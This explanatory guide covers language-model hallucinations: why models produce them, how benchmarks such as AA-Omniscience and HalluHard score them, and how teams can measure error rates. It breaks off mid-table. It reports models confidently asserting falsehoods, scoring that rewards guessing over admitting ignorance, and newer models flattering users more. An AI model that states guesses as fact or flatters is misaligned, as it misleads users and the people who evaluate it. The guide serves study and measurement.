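# How to detect hallucinations and judge, by domain, when language-model output can be trusted

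## What hallucinations are and why language models produce them

A hallucination is content that a language model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, state falsehoods in the same fluent, assured prose as truths, so the wording alone gives a reader little warning. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

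### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the text in a huge corpus of web pages, books and articles. In the second stage, post-training, they turn the resulting base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the pretraining corpus supplies only examples of fluent language, without labels marking statements as true or false. True sentences often fit the patterns of that corpus well, which is why a model trained this way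 can produce them, but a wrong date in the usual format fits almost as well as the correct one.

### Five kinds of error

A *factual error* is a false statement about the world. A model makes one if it names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. An *unfaithful statement* contradicts or goes beyond the documents that the model received, even if it happens to be true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Nobel example, also gives the example of an article about a company whose revenue missed analysts' expectations and a summary in which the company exceeded them. A faithful summary would be *grounded*, meaning that an identifiable passage in the article would support each statement.

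In a *reasoning error*, the model has everything it needs and still reaches a wrong result. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other assistants from early 2025 gave answers as high as 7. Models receive the word as chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1.

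Many products fetch documents and give them to the model before it answers, a step called retrieval. A *retrieval error* occurs when, for example, a customer asks about the current refund policy, and the model accurately quotes a three-year-old policy that the search returned. *Stale knowledge* looks much the same to the customer but comes from the model's training data. A model whose training text ended in early 2023 may name Annie Ernaux as the latest Nobel laureate in literature, which was correct until the next prize was announced that October.

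All five look alike to a reader, but they need different checks. Comparing an answer with the fetched documents will catch the bad earnings summary but miss the outdated refund policy.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about which of these errors count as hallucinations. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and the model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues observe that a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true. The disagreement arose as the term's meaning broadened. In machine translation, it first meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers extended it to anything the document does not support,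 and once models began answering questions without a source document, it came to cover false statements too.

Some definitions of hallucination compare a model's output with its training data. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a framework in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so even a true statement would count if Wikipedia lacked it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factuality and uses "extrinsic hallucination" only for content that deviates from the training data. In summarisation, "extrinsic" has long meant a statement that the source document neither confirms nor contradicts. Anyone comparing two published rates of extrinsic hallucination should first check which sense each one uses.

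Product teams usually care about every wrong output. Product Talk's *Hallucination*, a glossary entry written for them, applies the term to any detail, quote or fact that is not in the source or is not true, such as a job title that nobody mentioned in an interview. *HAD*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), uses eleven narrower categories, but a recommendation from Liu and colleagues is more useful to engineers. They recommend stating, before counting errors, what serves as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. This also applies to agents, which are models that take actions as well as write. If a payment form has only the buttons "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", an agent that tries to click "Submit" has hallucinated a button. An agent that reads the form correctly but presses "Cancel" by mistake has made a planning error, which needs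 a different fix.

Even a careful definition leaves hard cases. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no matter. If a summary of a doctor's consultation wrongly says the patient vomited, the error could change the treatment, whereas wrongly saying the patient's wife vomited probably will not. A system that makes more errors can therefore be better if fewer of them are harmful. Reiter also counts misleading statements as hallucinations even when they are literally true. One basketball report read "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but he was playing for the other team. Some statements can't be settled by any fact, such as a travel site's description of an attraction 10 km away as close.

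### Why pretraining leads to errors

Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang put forward the best-known explanation of hallucination in September 2025. *Nature* published a revised version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. The explanation combines a theorem about pretraining with an argument about how the field grades models.

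The theorem compares writing valid text with the seemingly easier job of recognising it. Take all plausible texts and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now build a test, which the authors call Is-It-Valid. Half its items come from the training text, which they generously assume to be free of mistakes, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test: look up the probability it assigns to a text, and label the text valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. The theorem then states:

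error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's output falls above the cut-off and how often training text does.

The factor of 2 arises because errors and valid texts each make up half of the test. Suppose the model wrongly accepts an error as valid. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gave it a probability above 1/|E|, so it appears in the model's output at least twice as often as in the test. Now suppose the model wrongly rejects a valid text. A calibrated model's output falls below the cut-off as often as real text does, and because errors far outnumber valid texts, nearly all of that low-probability output must be errors. Pretraining keeps δ small because, if scaling the probabilities of the high-probability texts up or down would improve the model's predictions, training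 would tend to make that change.

Whatever makes valid text hard to recognise also makes it hard to write. A model that has read enough will recognise a misspelt word it has never seen, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI gives the example of pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm can learn to label them with the pet's date of birth. When the training text lacks a fact of this kind, the model can do little better than guess whether a statement about it is valid. Its error rate on such judgements is therefore near one half, which pushes the lower bound on its writing errors towards 100%.

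Nobody can count the facts missing from a training corpus, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" applies this estimate to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once are used to estimate how many never appeared, so the theorem does not require that models be unable to memorise a fact from a single mention. Country capitals appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

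The exact bound subtracts some corrections from the 20%, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This correction is about half a percentage point with a billion examples, but 90 points with ten thousand. The second figure exceeds the 20% itself, so the bound is useful only for large training sets. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the argument that left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know"; the newer version includes both. According to the *Nature* paper, follow-up experiments largely confirm the predicted link between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear once.

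Hallucinations also have causes other than missing facts. Base models repeat falsehoods from their training text, make errors on questions unlike any in that text, and have weaknesses in how they represent information, such as the one that causes the letter-counting error.

### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could correct much of this by teaching a model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it has not fully done so because of how benchmarks are scored. Benchmarks are the standard question sets on which developers compare models, and most give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention, however uncertain the model is. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Nine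 of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. By OpenAI's figures, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never abstained. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would rank o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini.

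Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model generated two answers, judged whether they agreed, and withheld the answer if they did not. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%. Its accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, and the other three models lost accuracy too. A team judged on accuracy alone would therefore have rejected the safeguard. To remedy this, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

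This part of the case is weaker than the theorem. It establishes that common scoring rewards guessing, and developers who try to raise those scores plausibly end up with models that guess. But neither the theorem nor the SimpleQA comparison measures how much of any particular model's error rate comes from this pressure. Developers also have other incentives, and the *Nature* paper itself notes that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

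### What the argument does not show

Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion, drawn by newspapers and some researchers, that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the system is badly calibrated in the sense of δ, meaning that its output does not follow the distribution of ordinary text. The lower bound applies to base models, and few products give users direct access to one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the work, Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

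A system that looks things up can avoid errors that its model would make from memory. But when the search finds nothing useful, accuracy-based grading still favours a guess, and search does not help a model count letters.

The theory does not explain invented references well. Books and papers tend to be listed in many places, such as home pages, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so few of them should be facts that appear only once. Yet made-up citations became one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The newest models almost never cite works that do not exist, according to Gubailovsky's report on a Stanford study, *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (in Russian). An engineer who tests a product only for fake citations, the famous failure of 2023,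 may now find none and wrongly conclude that its other answers are reliable.

### How to score a detector

A detector is any procedure that gives an output a score for the risk that it is wrong. It can be a hand-written rule, a second model acting as grader, or a number computed from the first model's probabilities. To turn the score into a decision, a team picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Suppose a product gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the detector does this:

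| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right answers | 70 | 830 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 80 of 150 (53%). *Recall* is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, here 80 of 100 (80%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of right answers that it flags, here 70 of 900 (7.8%). Of the 850 answers it does not flag, 20 are wrong (about 2.4%), compared with 10% of all answers before filtering.

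Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. In a product where only 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the same detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would flag 16 wrong answers and about 76 right ones. Precision would drop to 17%, and reviewers would spend most of their time checking correct answers.

All these figures change with the threshold. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across every threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random wrong output scores as riskier than a random right one, with ties counting half. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Chance gives 50%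 and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC doesn't reflect how rare errors are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still send reviewers far more false alarms than real errors.

### What a detector can see

A team's access to the model determines which detectors it can use. With *text only*, it can only send prompts and read answers, but it can still compare an answer with a source, run code that the model wrote, or ask the same question several times. Repeating the question would have exposed the three birthdays. Researchers often call such errors confabulations, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers that a model gives when it lacks the knowledge to support one. Repeating the question does not expose a popular misconception that the model gives every time.

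Some providers also return *token probabilities*, the numbers from which the software chose each token. A low probability can indicate that a name or date is unreliable. But the probabilities depend on the wording as well as the fact, so if a correct answer can be phrased in twenty ways, each phrasing may have a low probability. Post-training can also distort them. OpenAI's published plots for GPT-4 show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and Vempala notes that post-training reduced this calibration.

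*Internal activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to each token. Reading them requires the model's weights, so only the developer can do it unless the weights are open. A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic published in March 2025 gives some reason to expect useful signals in them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports that the model declines to answer by default, and that features responding to familiar subjects switch this default off. Hallucinations can occur when a familiar name switches it off but the model has no specific information about that name. That would explain why a model may decline a question about an obscure person and invent an answer about a well-known one. A team that uses a model through a provider's text interface cannot observe this error directly and has to infer it from the answers.

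## Using public benchmarks to estimate how reliable a model is in a domain

A team that hasn't built anything yet has no answers of its own to check, but it can use public benchmark results to shortlist models and guess which kinds of question they will answer poorly. Two recent benchmarks are useful for this. AA-Omniscience, from November 2025, measures what a model knows from memory and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. HalluHard, from February 2026, measures whether the cited sources support the claims in long answers. Some models do well on one and badly on the other, so the scores are of little use to a team that doesn't know what each one measures.

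### Why older tests no longer separate models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. SimpleQA, the set of short questions on which o4-mini scored 24%, is close to saturation for models that can search the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search and an estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is in error, so a perfect model would score only about two points higher.

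The best models now also make few errors on tests of longer answers. In LongFact, models write at length about topics that the web covers well, and in FActScore they write biographies. On a chart that OpenAI published for GPT-5 and related models with browsing switched on, the lowest hallucination rates are 0.6% and 0.8% on the two parts of LongFact and 1.0% on FActScore. Vectara replaced the original test set for its hallucination leaderboard after models bunched together at the top. A rate below 1% on a test of this kind is evidence that a model is reliable on well-documented subjects, but it is little evidence about an obscure drug interaction or a minor software library.

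Old tests also contain bad questions. Stanford HAI reports that 2% to 42% of questions are invalid, depending on the benchmark, across nine widely used ones. Its chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty items among the 50 that a screening method ranks as most suspect, so the share across a whole test is probably lower. Even so, a one-point gap between two models on such a test is not a reason to choose one over the other.

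### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, built AA-Omniscience to reward models for abstaining rather than guessing. The launch version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tested them on models from many laboratories to keep them hard, and revised or dropped ambiguous ones. For example, it dropped a question asking when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, which tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

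The models work without documents or search. Their instructions ask for a short answer and tell them that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A grading model then puts each response into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Writing c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three published measures are:

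accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that abstained on every question would also score zero, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models at launch. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

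The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. It describes what the model does when it lacks the full answer, so it measures restraint more than reliability. It also depends on some strict grading. The grading instructions used at launch mark "1.5" as incorrect when the answer is version 1.5.0 of the Python library NumPy, although many users would call that reply incomplete.

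### From 4.8 to 67 in a year

When the benchmark launched, only three models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high) each answered 39% of questions correctly, against 36% for Claude, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Those rates apply to the 61% of questions that each model failed to get right, which implies that Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%.

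Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed saturated questions and the 600 it had made public, repaired others and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. For December 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new questions than on the old, so easier questions do not explain the rise from 4.8 to 67.

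Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%. Gemini 4 Argon also rounds to 4%, and LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%. Its name suggests a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, but a small model can get a low rate by abstaining often. Gemini 4 Carbon must also leave many questions without a full answer. The three best net scores all belong to settings of Claude Fable 5.2, and the lowest of them is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can be no higher than that. With a 4% hallucination rate, it can therefore have at most about 66% of the questions right and at most about 4% wrong. For some products, having so few wrong answers is better than having a higher net score.

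Comparisons should use scores from the same version of the test and the same grader. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grading models for its broader Intelligence Index in August, scores rose slightly because the grading had improved.

### The same wrong answers, three different rates

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score and, by the benchmark's own definition, a hallucination rate above half. On 100 questions, its accuracy of 79 means 79 right answers. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so its score of 67 implies 12 wrong answers. The remaining 9 are partial answers or abstentions. The table compares it with an invented, more cautious model. Only Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score are published figures, and the rest are derived or invented.

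| On 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 50 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Partial answer or abstention | 9 | 48 |
| Net score | 67 | 48 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 2% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | about 13% | about 4% |
| Wrong, as a share of non-correct responses | about 57% | 4% |

The 13% is based on counting all nine remaining responses as abstentions. If some were partial answers, the share would be slightly lower. The 57% is also approximate because the published scores are whole numbers. Depending on how they were rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

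The 13% matters to someone reading the product's answers. The 57% matters to an engineer who wants to know how the model behaves when it doesn't know an answer, but it can mislead anyone who tracks it over time. Suppose the next version of the model correctly answers five of the nine questions it used to decline and still gets the same 12 wrong. Accuracy rises to 84%, yet the hallucination rate also rises, from 57% to 75%, because the 12 wrong answers are now divided by 16 failures instead of 21.

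Which of the two models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one, so the model with 79 right answers scores much higher. The two models are equally good when a wrong answer does 2.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That ratio is probably lower for a product that looks up half-remembered film titles, and surely higher for one that states drug doses.

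### What the domain results can tell you

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson et al., 2025) reported that no model led in every domain when the benchmark launched. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Rankings below first place also varied by domain. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A team that picks a model for a medical product from the overall ranking may therefore pick the wrong one, although the 2025 winners are no guide to the models of late 2026.

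Artificial Analysis publishes the domain results for version 1.1 as a chart that colours models within each domain from red for the lowest score to green for the highest. Readers can use the chart to choose a model for law, but not to judge whether models' answers are safer to trust in law than in health, because the best model in each domain is green however many questions it gets wrong.

A team could run the public questions to get its own figures, but the sample is small. The 600 public questions at launch averaged about 100 per domain. With an error rate of 12%, chance alone would move a result from 100 questions by about six points either way. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues advise against relying on domain results from the public set.

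### How HalluHard works

HalluHard resembles the ordinary use of most products more closely than benchmarks of isolated, short-answer questions do. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding. After the model's first reply, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the model to put citations beside its factual claims in every turn.

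The legal questions come mostly from an existing research set, with some modelled on past California bar exams. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. The medical questions draw on published guidelines, such as those of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of the first three domains and all 200 in coding.

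In law, research and medicine, a judge model that can search the web and read full documents checks up to five claims from each reply. A claim fails if the cited source does not exist as described or does not fully support the claim. One failed claim was that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The reply cited the right paper with the right details, but the paper stresses that the benchmark's answers should not change over time.

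Coding is scored differently because code rarely carries citations. The judge checks the whole reply for packages, imports or functions that do not exist, such as a call to `pandas.read_jsonl`, and a single one fails the reply. The coding figures are therefore shares of replies, while those for the other domains are shares of claims. A lower figure for coding does not mean that coding is safer, and the average of all four domains mixes two units.

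### HalluHard's results by domain

These are hallucination rates in per cent for a selection of the models that Fan and colleagues tested:

| Model | Average | Medicine | Research | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
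| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 38.2 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 35.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 46.0 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8 | 83.8 | 87.3 | 46.9 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 55.7 | 74.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 67.1 | 62.5 |

The newest of these models date from December 2025, so the absolute scores are a year old. The differences between columns, and between rows with and without search, are more likely to still hold.

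Web search cuts Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, but the effect varies widely by domain. The rate falls by more than 50 points in research and medicine and by about 12 in law, and it rises slightly in coding. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking improves greatly in coding but gets slightly worse in law. Claude Opus 4.5 does far worse in medicine than in law when it answers from memory, but law is its worst domain when it uses search. A description such as "this model is weak in medicine" is therefore incomplete without information about where the model gets its facts.

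Search mainly reduces bad references. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of claims that the source failed to support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT. Part of the reason is that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. A product that gives its model the full text avoids this problem and might do better than these figures suggest.

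### Rare facts may matter more than the subject

The table doesn't reliably rank subjects by risk, because some of the gap between law and research may come from the choice of questions. The research questions deliberately include little-cited papers, while the legal ones include bar exam problems about doctrines that every textbook covers.

Fan and colleagues tested models with 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research and science. Whether the subject of a question was obscure or made up affected hallucination much more than the domain, which did not seem to matter. Models often abstained when asked about a painting or paper that does not exist, but tended to guess about real ones that few people have written about, for example when asked for the dimensions of a work by a lesser-known artist. The researchers suspect that the little information about an obscure item in the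 training data is just enough to encourage a guess. The popular test of asking a chatbot about invented names will therefore make a model look more careful than it is.

The coding results show the same pattern. GPT-5 without thinking invented something in 28.7% of its replies about Python, 62.0% about Elixir and 63.3% about Scala. All three are software engineering, but Python is far more common in public code. For a first estimate of reliability, the amount of online text about the product's specific topic may be a better guide than the broad subject.

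### Later turns and more reasoning

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rise as the conversation goes on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the text the model reads before each reply. They found some direct evidence of this on research questions, where about 4% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. Because most did not reappear, copying probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The instructions for legal follow-ups also call for questions about specific precedents and principles, which may be harder than the opening question.

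Hallucination rates for coding fall in later turns. Coding conversations tend to start with a request to build something and narrow to a single function or bug, which leaves the model less room to invent. A team whose users hold long conversations can expect rates to rise if those users ask for finer detail and fall if they narrow to a smaller problem.

Models usually hallucinate less when they reason before answering, but more reasoning does not reliably reduce hallucinations further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reason more also write more detailed answers, and every added detail can be wrong. GPT-5.2 cited 920 different references at high effort, compared with 647 with reasoning off. DeepSeek's reasoning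 model did no better than its ordinary one. GPT-5 did slightly worse with thinking than without it in Python, but better in the other three languages.

### Why a model can do well on one test and badly on the other

AA-Omniscience and HalluHard rank Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 in opposite order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on AA-Omniscience at launch, 26%, while GPT-5 at its high setting had a rate of 81%. On HalluHard, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 79.5%, the third worst of 17 configurations. GPT-5, with thinking at the default medium effort, averaged 64.8% and had a lower rate than Claude Haiku 4.5 in all four domains.

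Both results are valid. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 16% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, and its low hallucination rate came from declining to answer the rest. HalluHard gives models little opportunity to abstain, because the user wants a full, cited answer and the score covers the claims a model does make. Fan and colleagues saw far more abstention on their short questions than in the long conversations, so a model that abstains on short questions won't necessarily do so when writing a longer answer.

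The two tests also define errors differently. AA-Omniscience gives full credit for a true answer from memory, while HalluHard fails a true statement if the cited page does not support it. The first standard matters to someone who needs the correct section number of a statute, but a lawyer who will paste the citation into a filing needs both.

### Turning the scores into a first estimate

A team might plan an assistant that answers questions about employment law and links to its sources. The nearest public figure is HalluHard's law result with search, where roughly a third of claims failed for the two models tested. Newer models have probably improved on this, but the team's users may ask about local rules that appear on few websites, which would push the rate up. The team's own rate could therefore be higher or lower than the benchmark's. The figure is still reason enough to budget for citation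 checks from the start and to have them in place before launch.

Some benchmarks match particular tasks more closely. In Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, models produce legal documents from source files, and any material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero. Artificial Analysis also runs MLCR-AA, which tests reasoning over long, fragmented medical records and requires that a correct answer not contradict the record. For a tool that summarises patient files, MLCR-AA is a better starting point than the health questions in AA-Omniscience, which test what a model remembers about medicine.

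Who made the test also matters. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's own model leads Google's factuality benchmark, although outside data and a private question set reduce the concern that the test favors it. AA-Omniscience has a subtler problem, because GPT-5 wrote the launch questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording could favor models of the same family. All of those questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the US and the UK, so the scores are weak evidence for a product that answers in Polish about Polish tax.

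No public score reflects a product's own prompt, documents or users, but a team can test the effect of the prompt at low cost by running the public questions twice, once with the benchmark's instructions and once with the product's. Comparing the two runs shows whether the product's wording has made the model more willing to guess. An instruction to be helpful and always give an answer could undo much of the restraint for which the model was shortlisted. The public questions are a reasonable substitute for the full set, because across 86 models, net scores on the public questions of version 1.1 differed from those on the private ones by only 0.2 points on average.

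## Measuring the error rate on your own traffic

A team with real users, or even a pilot group, can measure its product's error rate instead of estimating it from benchmarks. The team draws a random sample of the product's answers, has people mark the errors, and computes a rate for each domain. A domain is a combination of subject, task and source of facts. In an assistant for a company's employees, answering holiday questions from the staff handbook is one domain, and answering employment-law questions from a web search is another. Computing the rates takes minutes, but deciding what counts as an error and getting people to notice errors are much harder.

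### Writing down what counts as an error

Labellers need written rules before they see any answers, or each will settle the close cases differently. One close case is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, by the monitoring-software company Langfuse, recommends treating unsupported and false claims alike, because a product that is supposed to ground its answers in documents can't verify a claim those documents don't contain. This rule suits a simple pass-or-fail rate, but labellers should still record which kind of error they found, because the fixes differ.

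Hedged mistakes are also hard to classify. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition for hallucination detectors, annotators counted a fabricated claim as a hallucination if the model stated it as fact, but recorded an ordinary error if the model gave a wrong answer and expressed doubt. A team may prefer a different rule, but changing it halfway will make a cautious model appear to improve or get worse when only the rule has changed.

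The rules should also specify how much outside knowledge labellers may use. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) gave their annotators worked examples in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. If an article describes a company that will "pick, pack, ship" products, the answer that the company handles fulfilment logistics is supported because it paraphrases the article. But an answer that calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar goes beyond an article that mentions only "Docter", however well known the fact is.

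### Severity and omissions

Langfuse advises against grading answers from 1 to 5, since nobody knows what a 3 means. A severity scale avoids this problem if labellers first decide whether a claim passes, and then assign each failure a level that describes its consequence. For the employee assistant, the levels might be:

| Level | Consequence | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The employee would act the same way | Gives the wrong section number of the handbook |
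| Moderate | The employee loses time or money but can recover | Names the wrong form for parental leave |
| Severe | The employee could lose a job or a legal right | Gives a deadline for a legal claim that is later than the real one |

An answer can also do harm by leaving something out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) penalizes AI systems both for recommending harmful medical actions and for failing to recommend necessary ones. Specialists rated 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in 100 real consultation cases, using a scale that combines how appropriate an action is with the World Health Organization's definitions of severity. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions, which a count of false statements would miss, made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

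*IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, supports the same conclusion. All six models had higher average scores for harm by omission than for harm by commission. This gap is better evidence than the ranking of the models, because the grader, Opus, was also one of the six and had the lowest omission score.

Labellers can't highlight a missing sentence, so they should list the essential points before they read the answer. The team should report omissions as a separate rate. Otherwise it may reduce its hallucination rate by making answers shorter and not notice that they leave out more of the essential points.

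### Counting claims or answers

A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that you can check on its own. If each claim is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims is entirely right with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The same product therefore has an error rate of 1% per claim and about 26% per answer.

Real errors often cluster, for instance when a model misreads one document and builds a whole paragraph on it. A thousand such answers would contain about 300 wrong claims, which would affect 30% of answers if each were in a different answer, but only 3% if each affected answer contained ten. A team that wants to know both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain an error therefore has to measure each directly.

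The two units can even rank models differently. These are the figures for four models from 2024 and 2025 in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

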